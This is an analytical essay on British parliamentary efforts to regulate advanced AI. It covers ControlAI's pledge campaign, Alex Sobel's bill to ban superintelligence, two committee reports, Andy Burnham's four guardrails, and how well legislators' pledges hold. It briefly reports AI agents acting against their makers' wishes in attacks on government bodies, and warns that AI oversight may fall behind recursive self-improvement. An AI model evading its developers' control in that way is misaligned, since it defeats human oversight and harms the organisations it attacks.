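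Narayan would have done better to argue that a ban in Britain alone would cost the country investment without preventing anyone else from building superintelligence, which is the most serious objection to Sobel's bill. But his claim that Britain had already banned superintelligence made that objection harder to use, because it implied that a national ban was acceptable if it required no new legislation.

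### Twelfth in the queue on 13 November

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's calendar for that day lists 28 private members' bills, with Sobel's twelfth. The Conservative MP for Christchurch had 13 bills on the list, five of them ahead of Sobel's.

The Commons begins at 9.30 on Fridays and stops debating contested bills at 2.30, so a bill in twelfth place almost never gets a debate. MPs commonly spend most or all of those five hours on the first two or three bills. When the time runs out, a clerk reads the titles of the remaining bills, and each can advance only if not a single MP calls out "Object". A government whip often does this for bills that ministers oppose. The sponsor can then choose another Friday, when the bill will probably be far down the list again.

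Sobel's bill was therefore almost certainly not debated. The calendar shows only the order planned for the day, so it doesn't show whether an MP objected or Sobel postponed the bill beforehand. In either case, the bill would still have been waiting for its second reading.

The bill failed without MPs voting on whether to ban superintelligence, just as they had not voted on Sobel's shutdown amendment in June. This was convenient for ministers, who could stop the bill without defending their reasons in the chamber, but it left supporters unable to show how many MPs would vote for it. The letter remained the best measure of the bill's support at Westminster.

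Supporters had other ways to get a debate. On 18 November, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that the Plaid Cymru MP was to open a debate on the subject. "We owe it to future generations to act while we still can," Lake said. The word "first" is questionable, because he and other MPs had discussed AI safety for 90 minutes in Westminster Hall the previous December. A backbencher's debate can put pressure on a minister, but it cannot change the law or oblige the government to do so.

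### What two committees recommended

Two parliamentary committees asked for new AI laws that autumn, but neither asked for the ban in Sobel's bill. Select committees have more standing than a list of signatories because they take evidence and agree a report, and the government normally has to reply in writing.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers that Sobel chairs, published its report on 14 September. It objected that existing law puts most of the responsibility on organisations that use AI rather than those that develop it (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026). For example, if an employer buys a biased hiring tool, a rejected applicant may have a claim against the employer, while the developer faces much less pressure to correct the fault.

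The committee wanted an AI bill to create a single regulator that would monitor how AI systems perform and evaluate models before the public can use them. The AI Security Institute's tests depend on companies agreeing to take part, and the new regulator would change that. The committee's main examples, the collection of biometric data without consent and algorithms biased against marginalised groups, are problems with existing systems. A superintelligence bill would address neither, and a regulator busy with thousands of ordinary products might pay little attention to superintelligence.

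Evaluation before release would also miss a system that a company built and used only in its own laboratory. The EU's AI Act and Sobel's March amendment have similar gaps. The committee's regulator could close the gap, but only if the bill gave it powers over development as well as release.

A government spokesperson replied that Britain had "the best-resourced security institute in the world", which would help develop the necessary standards and safeguards. The spokesperson did not promise a bill, and the reply was close to what the minister had told the Lords in July.

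The other report, *Guardrails for Growth*, came from a House of Commons committee on business and science on 18 November. It identified ten gaps in Britain's approach and recommended a regulator with the power to pause or ban AI models. This was closer to Sobel's aim, because such a regulator could stop a dangerous project even if the company had broken no other rule.

It would still differ from a prohibition in how the decision is made. Under Sobel's bill, Parliament would ban superintelligence in advance, and a company that tried to build it would be committing a crime even if officials had never examined its work. Under the committee's plan, companies could continue until the regulator stopped them. The regulator would have to notice the danger in time and withstand pressure from a company that had already spent billions of pounds on the model. But it could respond to evidence and lift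 a ban when a developer had solved the problem, whereas the draft bill has no procedure for doing so.

The committee's plan also avoids much of the difficulty of defining superintelligence. Officials would judge actual models by their abilities and safeguards, so Parliament wouldn't need a definition that covered every dangerous system and no harmless one. An MP who accepts the warnings about loss of control but dislikes life sentences for a loosely defined offence would probably prefer the committee's plan.

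The campaign's total should not include the two committees' support, because a member can agree to a report that proposes a regulator and still oppose a ban. Sobel chaired one of the committees, so its report is not fully independent evidence that concern had spread beyond the existing campaigners, though he needed his colleagues' agreement to publish it.

### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

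Burnham announced a new approach at a 30 November hearing of the Liaison Committee, the select committee chairs who question the prime minister. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP whose own committee had just reported on AI safety, asked about companies beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Byrne (2026) published a transcript the same day in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

The prime minister had received a letter from the AI Security Institute the day before, and he read out two passages. In the first, the institute reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without people. Researchers call that recursive self-improvement. Each AI system designs a better successor, and each round may take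 less time than the last. If people are left out because they are too slow, there may be nobody who understands what the later systems have been trained to do.

In the second passage, the institute concluded that on the current course, AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", with potentially serious harm. It again warned that its conclusion was highly uncertain.

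Burnham was more definite than the institute had been in the two passages he quoted, where it expressed doubt about both the speed of progress and where it would lead. He told the committee that the prospect of recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months", and in the written announcement he described the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point". His reading of the advice is defensible, because a prime minister may reasonably act on a serious danger before experts are sure of it.

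He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed what his office called four guardrails. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), they are as follows:

- People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
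- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

When Burnham explained the third guardrail to the committee, he suggested that the experts might work inside the AI laboratories. Requiring companies to admit them would be a substantial change. An outside tester who sees only the finished model may miss a danger that is obvious to someone watching the training.

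Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency. Before the group's next meeting, in Miami, the AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. At home he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which is to manage the technology safely and get the most out of it.

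The first guardrail is closest to what the campaigners want. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, a strict rule that people must always control AI would forbid building it. But a developer could argue that it will have adequate controls by the time its system is ready. Burnham did not propose requiring the developer to prove this first, and his office's announcement does not mention superintelligence or Sobel's bill.

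Burnham and the campaigners agree even more closely about automated AI research. Sobel's bill would make it a crime to let AI take important research decisions without a person's approval. Burnham described the same practice as the route to a dangerous tipping point but proposed no limit on it. Under his guardrails, a company could automate most of its research as long as people could follow the work and intervene. Whether that would be enough depends on how well they could follow it, and the institute had just warned him that oversight might fall behind.

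### What companies have to obey

Very little in the announcement is binding on AI developers. The Prime Minister's Office wrote that Burnham "has asked" companies to be transparent and responsible and "is offering" them the institute's help with evaluations. In December the institute still could not compel anyone, which a peer had complained about in July.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Legal effect on AI developers |
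|---|---|---|
| Four guardrails | Proposed as the start of international talks | None |
| Manchester Compact | To be negotiated in the G20 | None unless countries write it into law or a treaty |
| International standards | The AI Security Institute to publish details for discussion | None |
| Independent evaluation | On offer from the institute | None, because companies can decline |
| AI cabinet committee | Announced, with Burnham as chair | None directly, though it could prepare a law |
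| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Still before Parliament | Security duties on firms within its scope, such as data centres, but no limit on what a model can do |
| Powers in the Crime and Policing Act | In force, but unused when Rough wrote in October | None until ministers make regulations |

The cyber bill, to which Sobel had tried to attach his shutdown power, was the only measure in the announcement that would create new legal duties. Organisations it covered, including companies that manage other firms' computer systems, would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines for breaking the rules. These are useful precautions against criminals with AI tools, and perhaps against an escaped AI agent, but they do not require anybody to stop developing such agents.

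The bill's new rules might also leave out the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, even though a recent attack on it prompted much of the urgency. Burnham had opened the session by describing the attack, and he thought its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. The government promised only an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover government services.

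The Budget also provided £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last spending review, for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not break down the £500 million, so it is unclear how much will go towards testing the most powerful models. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December.

The government had not yet kept even Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding regulation. The announcement also did not include the narrower security measures that the government was "exploring" in September, unless it meant the cyber bill. Diplomatic commitments can become law later, however, and a G20 standard could shape what national regulators require.

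Byrne raised the problem with relying on goodwill, telling Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the leading laboratories would accept the new principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to them directly, and that some people in the industry believed "intervention is needed". That may well be true, but a company can want rules for its whole industry and still keep its own secrets until a law forces it to publish them.

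### What moved the government

Between July and November, the government mostly just became more urgent about the issue. It still relied on the institute, international talks and existing bills, but the prime minister now described loss of control as a pressing danger and had taken personal charge of the subject. The campaign had spent two years asking ministers to do that, so it has a claim to some of the credit.

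On 11 September, the signatories asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an agreement on superintelligence. According to Breese, he promised at the Labour conference to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and to develop a "new global code". He adopted the forum the signatories had suggested, but not the ban they wanted him to seek there.

The timing fits other explanations just as well. The News International reports that on 12 September, the day after the letter, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed global regulation, independent monitoring of models during development and a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. The prime minister may have wanted a role for Britain, and he could have taken the idea of a global code from Amodei, from the parliamentarians or from his own officials, who would have been looking for a theme for the presidency anyway.

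Burnham's explanation in November suggests that the companies and the AI Security Institute influenced him more than backbenchers, peers or ControlAI did. He told Byrne that his intervention had come from conversations with the laboratories, the institute and other leaders, and he did not list the other three. Two days before the hearing he had telephoned Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask how worried they were and what governments should do. Politicians don't always name the people who influenced them, and warnings from company heads and government scientists sound more authoritative than pressure from one's own backbenchers. Still, his account is the most direct evidence available, and the content of the policy supports it, because independent checks inside laboratories are much closer to Amodei's proposal than to a criminal ban.

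The companies also had far better access to ministers than ControlAI did, judging by lgonza's count of meetings. That count ended before Burnham took office, but his calls that weekend suggest the companies kept their access.

The institute's letter was probably less important than its place in the announcement suggests. It arrived on a Sunday, and by Monday Burnham had four principles, a name for an agreement and a new cabinet committee. His staff must have prepared most of this earlier. The letter gave him an authoritative text to read out, but the advice that persuaded him probably came in conversation over the preceding days or weeks. Ministers had said in July that they would rely on the institute to tell them when to act, so its advice could matter more than any outside group's.

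The July incident alone cannot explain the shift, because the government answered it with an emergency response team and then rejected Sobel's bill. Breese describes reports that autumn of AI agents from American laboratories attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions followed. Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. After these attacks, the government probably needed little persuasion from campaigners. Criminals' use of AI tools is a reason for better defences, however, and only the agents that acted against their makers' wishes are evidence about loss of control.

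Members of Parliament may have had more influence through the committees than through the letter. Byrne wrote that his committee's report had set out many of the principles that Burnham "picked up", and he told the prime minister that the four guardrails echoed it. Byrne has an interest in saying so, and officials may have reached the same ideas separately. But his report came out less than two weeks before the announcement, and its proposals were much closer to the guardrails than Sobel's bill.

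The campaign probably contributed indirectly. It had made loss of control a familiar subject at Westminster before the autumn, and had taken its case to the prime minister's office at least once, so Burnham could expect MPs from several parties to welcome a warning that might have sounded eccentric in 2024. The letter itself is unlikely to have been decisive. If Burnham had mainly wanted to satisfy its signatories, the obvious concession was the binding regulation his own party had promised, and he did not offer it.

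## How well the pledges have held since 2024

ControlAI's reported British total has only gone up, most recently to "more than 125", the figure Ahmed gave at the end of July 2026. The Canadian and German lists are too new to have been tested much, so the British one is the best guide to whether this kind of support lasts. But the total can rise despite losses, if new names are added faster than old ones lapse or if nobody removes the old ones.

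No signatory is known to have asked ControlAI to remove their name. The six best-known supporters in December 2025 press coverage, including Viscount Camrose, Lord Browne and the bishop of Oxford, were all still on ControlAI's list in mid-May. This is weak evidence of continued support, since staying on a list takes no effort and leaving would invite questions.

### Seats lost and seats never tested

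Of the 125 signatories counted on 5 May, 25 sat in the Scottish Parliament or the Welsh Senedd, both of which held elections two days later. The seven in the Northern Ireland Assembly faced no election that year.

In mid-May, about a week after the vote, ControlAI's website still listed all 25 with their old titles and did not show who had been re-elected. There is no published tally of how many were, so the number of sitting legislators on the list could be anywhere from 100 to 125. Even if all nine Senedd signatories kept their seats, their share of the chamber would have fallen from 15% to about 9%, because the chamber grew from 60 members to 96 at that election.

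These losses matter less than their number suggests, because neither legislature can regulate AI companies in the way the statement's signatories want. The MPs' support matters most, and they have not faced a general election since giving it. The last one was in July 2024, before ControlAI had briefed anyone, and the next is not due until 2029.

Peers do not face elections, but some could lose their seats under a bill the government introduced in September 2024 to remove the remaining hereditary peers from the House of Lords. Eight of the 44 peers on the published list, including Camrose, Earl Howe and Lord Fairfax, held their seats as hereditary peers. Those removed without receiving a life peerage can still support the campaign, but they can no longer speak or vote for it in Parliament.

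Other campaigns' totals have the same problem. lgonza credits Zero Hour, the climate campaign most like ControlAI's, with the support of 192 MPs "since 2020", but hundreds of MPs left the Commons at a general election in that period. Such a total gradually becomes a record of everyone who ever agreed rather than a count of current supporters. ControlAI could avoid this by publishing the date of each signature and marking people who have left office.

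### What happens when a signatory joins the government

Under collective responsibility, British ministers must defend government policy in public and vote for it, or resign. If any of the 25 Labour MPs on the list joined Andy Burnham's government in July, they would not have had to disown the campaign statement, because it calls for regulation that Labour had promised and the government has never formally abandoned that promise.

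Signatories who became ministers would have had to stop acting on the pledge. A minister can't table an amendment against the government or demand to know when its AI bill will appear. After 8 September, when the government rejected Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, a minister could not have supported that bill either. Their names could stay on ControlAI's website for years without helping the campaign.

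The rule applies only within a single government. Naomi Long, who became Northern Ireland's justice minister in 2024, is on the list, but she serves in the Belfast executive, so decisions made in London do not bind her.

Opposition parties expect similar discipline from their front benches. Camrose is one of the six supporters ControlAI displays most prominently. When he spoke for the Conservative front bench in the Lords in January, he asked for an internationally agreed definition of human-level AI, a much milder request than the binding regulation he had endorsed.

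Departures from government, by contrast, have helped the campaign. Anneliese Dodds, another of the six, resigned as a minister in February 2025. Fifteen of the people who later wrote to Burnham were former ministers. They know how the government works and no longer have a post to lose, but being out of office also means that current ministers have less to offer them and less reason to fear them.

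### From regulation to a ban

More than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter of 11 September, which went further than the campaign statement by asking Burnham to back Sobel's bill. If all of them had been among the statement's 93 Westminster signatories, about three quarters of that original group would have gone on to endorse a ban.

The true share is probably lower, because the letter seems to have attracted new people. Of the five signatories Stan names, Robin Butler, John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster were on the campaign's list in May, but the broadcaster Floella Benjamin was not. She may have joined later, or she may be one of the five supporters ControlAI counted that month but did not name.

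| Letter signatories who had already signed the statement | Number out of 70 | Share of the 93 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 70 | 75% |
| Four in five, as among the five named | 56 | 60% |
| Half | 35 | 38% |

Five names are far too few to settle the matter, and reporters pick famous people, who may not be typical. But ControlAI published the letter and probably approached its existing supporters first, so the bottom row looks too pessimistic. The share is probably between a half and three quarters. That would be a good result for the campaign, because the bill goes much further than the statement.

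Signatories of the statement who did not sign the letter should not be counted as defectors. ControlAI gathered names for the statement over about 20 months and could follow up with people who had missed an email, while the letter was dated three days after Sobel introduced the bill, soon after the summer break. Some supporters will not have seen it in time. Others were on a front bench, or liked the idea of a ban but not life sentences for engineers. Only a signatory who read the letter and refused to sign would be evidence of support for regulation but not a ban, and ControlAI has not said how many refused.

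Not everyone who signed both texts was a convert. At least seven signatories of the statement had publicly argued for a ban or a moratorium before the letter existed: Sobel, Goldsmith, Fairfax, Ben Lake, Lord Hunt, Lord Clement-Jones and the bishop of Hereford. García Martínez says that politicians came to support a prohibition as they understood the problem better. The letter is consistent with that, but also with a simpler account in which people who had always wanted a ban signed the weaker text first because it was the only one available.

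Clement-Jones seems to have mixed up several texts. In the Lords debate of 29 January, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he said he had joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which he described as demanding a prohibition until there was scientific consensus and public support. Those two conditions come from a different document, the Statement on Superintelligence. He also told the House that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign and that its proposals included "banning deliberate superintelligence development". ControlAI does propose this ban, but the text those parliamentarians signed doesn't include it.

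Clement-Jones follows technology policy more closely than almost anyone else in the Lords. If even he did not clearly distinguish these demands, other signatories may have been unsure which they had endorsed. Some may have believed they had already publicly supported a ban, so signing the letter would have seemed redundant.

Sobel's public demands grew over time. In December 2025 he argued in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, published by LabourList, that the AI Security Institute could become the regulator for the most powerful systems, and that a bill aimed only at those systems would let specialised AI thrive. He proposed the shutdown amendment three months later, and the ban six months after that.

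### Who did more than sign

A signatory who gives a speech or sponsors an amendment has at least spent some time on the subject. The table includes people on the campaign's published list who took part in the main parliamentary events on advanced AI between December 2025 and September 2026.

| Action | Signatories known to have taken it |
|---|---|
| Spoke in the Commons debate on AI safety, 10 December | Dodds, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Lake |
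| Took part in the Lords debate of 8 January | Camrose, Clement-Jones, Fairfax, Goldsmith, Baroness Kidron |
| Took part in the Lords debate of 29 January | Clement-Jones, Foster, the bishop of Hereford, Hunt |
| Asked a question about superintelligence in the Lords | Baroness Berger, Hunt |
| Proposed or co-sponsored the shutdown amendment (NC12) | Sobel, Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, Duncan-Jordan, Lake, Brian Leishman, McDonnell, Sir Desmond Swayne, John Whitby |
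| Proposed adding AI products to the cyber bill in the Lords | Clement-Jones, Kidron |
| Introduced the bill to ban superintelligence | Sobel |

The table lists ten MPs and nine peers, about one in five of the 93 Westminster signatories. The real number is probably higher, because other signatories may have spoken in the debates and some MPs may have put their names to Sobel's bill. Much of the activity came from six people who appear more than once, including Clement-Jones, who appears three times.

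One in five is a decent rate for a subject that few of these politicians had thought about two years earlier. Most backbenchers seriously pursue a handful of causes and support many more when asked. The other four fifths may yet vote as the campaign wants, but there is no evidence either way so far.

Some MPs who were not on ControlAI's published list in May also acted. George Freeman, Samantha Niblett and Iqbal Mohamed were among the shutdown amendment's eleven co-sponsors, according to UK Parliament's page for it, and Mohamed had also opened the December debate. The list therefore leaves out some of the MPs most willing to help, probably because signing and acting appeal to different people. A politician who wants to stay on good terms with AI companies might prefer a narrow emergency power to a general statement that superintelligence would compromise national security.

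Much of the activity depended on help from campaigners. According to Parallel Parliament, Hunt, like Fairfax, thanked ControlAI for its support when he opened his debate. The organisation also worked on the amendment and the bill. The speeches and amendments might therefore become rarer if ControlAI lost its funding or moved its British staff abroad, even if every signatory still agreed with the statement.

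Some signatories have also worked on other problems with AI. Duncan-Jordan opened a debate on 8 July about AI's effect on society, and Beyond the Vote's *Societal Impact of AI* (2026) records him calling for radical changes to taxation, welfare and industrial strategy so that everyone could benefit. These concerns are reasonable, and more of his constituents in Poole probably worry about their jobs than about superintelligence. Campaigners on extinction risk have to compete with these issues for the attention of their own supporters.

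### No vote against the whips

None of the actions in the table, such as speaking in a debate or sponsoring an amendment that never came to a vote, required an MP to defy their party. Labour has at different times suspended three of the sponsors, McDonnell, Duncan-Jordan and Leishman, from its parliamentary party for rebelling, mainly over welfare. So they might well vote for a shutdown power against the government's wishes, but whips expect that and plan for it. Ministers would learn much more from a first rebellion by a loyal Labour MP.

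The House of Commons debated the shutdown amendment on 16 June without voting on it. In the closest vote held that day, as Labour MP Valerie Vaz recorded, the government defeated a proposal on sharing information with foreign authorities by 246 to 162. If the shutdown amendment had split the House the same way, and all 25 Labour signatories had then switched from the government's side, the government would still have won by 221 to 187. Defeating the government would have taken 43 switches.

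Even that calculation overstates the campaign's strength, because it assumes that the opposition parties would have voted together for the amendment and that every Labour signatory would have rebelled. The government had also brought fewer than 260 of its roughly 400 MPs to vote that day and could have summoned more if it had expected a close result.

Sobel's bill did not lead to a vote either. Its second reading was planned for 13 November, but UK Parliament's calendar no longer lists it for that day, so he most likely moved it to another. Two years after the campaign began, no MP had yet faced a vote in which the pledge conflicted with the party whip.

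### The Conservative Environment Network after an election

A parliamentary group can shrink quickly. Conservative insiders founded the Conservative Environment Network to promote broad environmental principles within their party. The number of MPs in the network fell from a peak of more than 130, about 37% of all Conservative MPs, to 49 after the 2024 general election.

lgonza takes this as evidence of how fragile it is to organise within a single party. That is right as far as it goes, but the network lost members because the voters removed them, not because they changed their minds. The Conservatives fell from 365 seats at the 2019 election to 121, and 49 is about 40% of 121. So the network kept its share of the party, or even increased it slightly. lgonza's comparison table gives its current size as 80, which may include peers or people who joined after the election.

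ControlAI is better protected because its signatories come from nine parties, but it is still vulnerable to a bad result for Labour, which supplied 25 of the 44 MPs on the published list. If Labour lost two thirds of its seats, as the Conservatives did, and its signatories did no better than their colleagues, about eight of the 25 would keep their seats. The campaign would then have to recruit again among many new MPs, though it would have experienced staff and a list of peers to show them, neither of which it had in 2024.

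In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which sets Britain's targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The network had recently included two fifths of her MPs, but it did not stop her. Its members had agreed to general principles, which are hard to hold anyone to when the party leadership decides that a particular policy has become too expensive.

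### The Big Ask

The Climate Change Act, which Badenoch wants to repeal, also began as a campaign demand. Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in May 2005 with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead, to call for legally binding cuts in emissions. Eventually 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support. Eighteen months after the launch, the government included a climate bill in the Queen's Speech, and it became law in November 2008.

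This is the most hopeful precedent for ControlAI, because signing that motion required as little of a legislator as signing the campaign statement, and a law still followed. The idea also had a difficult start. lgonza points out that no country had passed a binding national climate law by 2005, although most people accepted climate change by then.

But the Big Ask put far more pressure on MPs. About 200,000 people wrote to theirs, 20 times the number of emails that ControlAI's British subscribers had sent by May 2026, and more than 100 organisations joined the coalition behind it. Almost every MP would have heard from constituents who cared about the subject. ControlAI mostly went to politicians directly, which is quicker and cheaper but means few of them would expect to lose votes by doing nothing.

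The campaign also benefited from competition between the parties. David Cameron, then leader of the Conservative opposition, called for a climate bill in 2006, and Labour did not want to look less serious about the environment. No party leader with a chance of becoming prime minister has yet made a similar demand about superintelligence.

It also helped that the Climate Change Act mainly places duties on the government, which has to set emissions limits and report on whether the country meets them. No company had to stop what it was doing on the day the Act passed. Sobel's bill would threaten particular companies with enormous fines and their staff with prison, so it would immediately create determined opponents.

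The most important difference is that the government adopted the Big Ask's proposal, so Labour MPs who had signed the motion could keep their word by following the whip. The Act passed almost unanimously. The Big Ask therefore shows that signatures can help persuade a government, but not that MPs will stand by them when the government refuses. By late 2026 ControlAI's campaign had already run for longer than the Big Ask had when ministers took up the climate bill, but Burnham had neither backed Sobel's bill nor promised one of his own.

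### Pledges that met a whipped vote

Because most votes in the Commons follow party instructions, political scientists sometimes estimate MPs' opinions from the motions they sign rather than from their votes. On that view, a signature is fairly good evidence of an MP's opinion. It is much poorer evidence of how the MP will vote when the whips object, and two British cases from 2010 and 2011 conflict on this point.

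The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union, started in March 2011. That October, 81 Conservative MPs defied their whips to vote for a referendum. The House rejected the motion by a large majority, but the size of the rebellion alarmed the party leadership, and Britain held a referendum in 2016.

lgonza does not show how many of the 81 rebels had signed the pledge, and the pledge probably did not turn many of them into rebels. They had opposed the European Union for years, and so had many of their local party members and the newspapers they read. Few of ControlAI's signatories have convictions of that age about AI, or activists at home who would thank them for a rebellion.

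The other case is the promise on university tuition fees. Before the 2010 general election, the National Union of Students asked candidates to pledge to vote against any increase, and all 57 Liberal Democrats who won seats had signed. The party then entered a coalition government, which proposed to raise the maximum fee to £9,000 a year. Only 21 of the 57 voted against the increase. Those who had become ministers were bound by collective responsibility, and many of the others put the survival of the coalition first. The party lost all but eight of its seats in 2015, partly because of the broken promise.

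The students' pledge named a specific vote, so anyone could see who had broken it. ControlAI's campaign statement doesn't mention a vote or a bill, which means a Labour signatory could oppose Sobel's bill, or a shutdown power, and still truthfully say they support some other kind of binding regulation. The people who signed the letter to Burnham endorsed a particular bill, and if it ever comes to a vote, they would have to explain voting against it.
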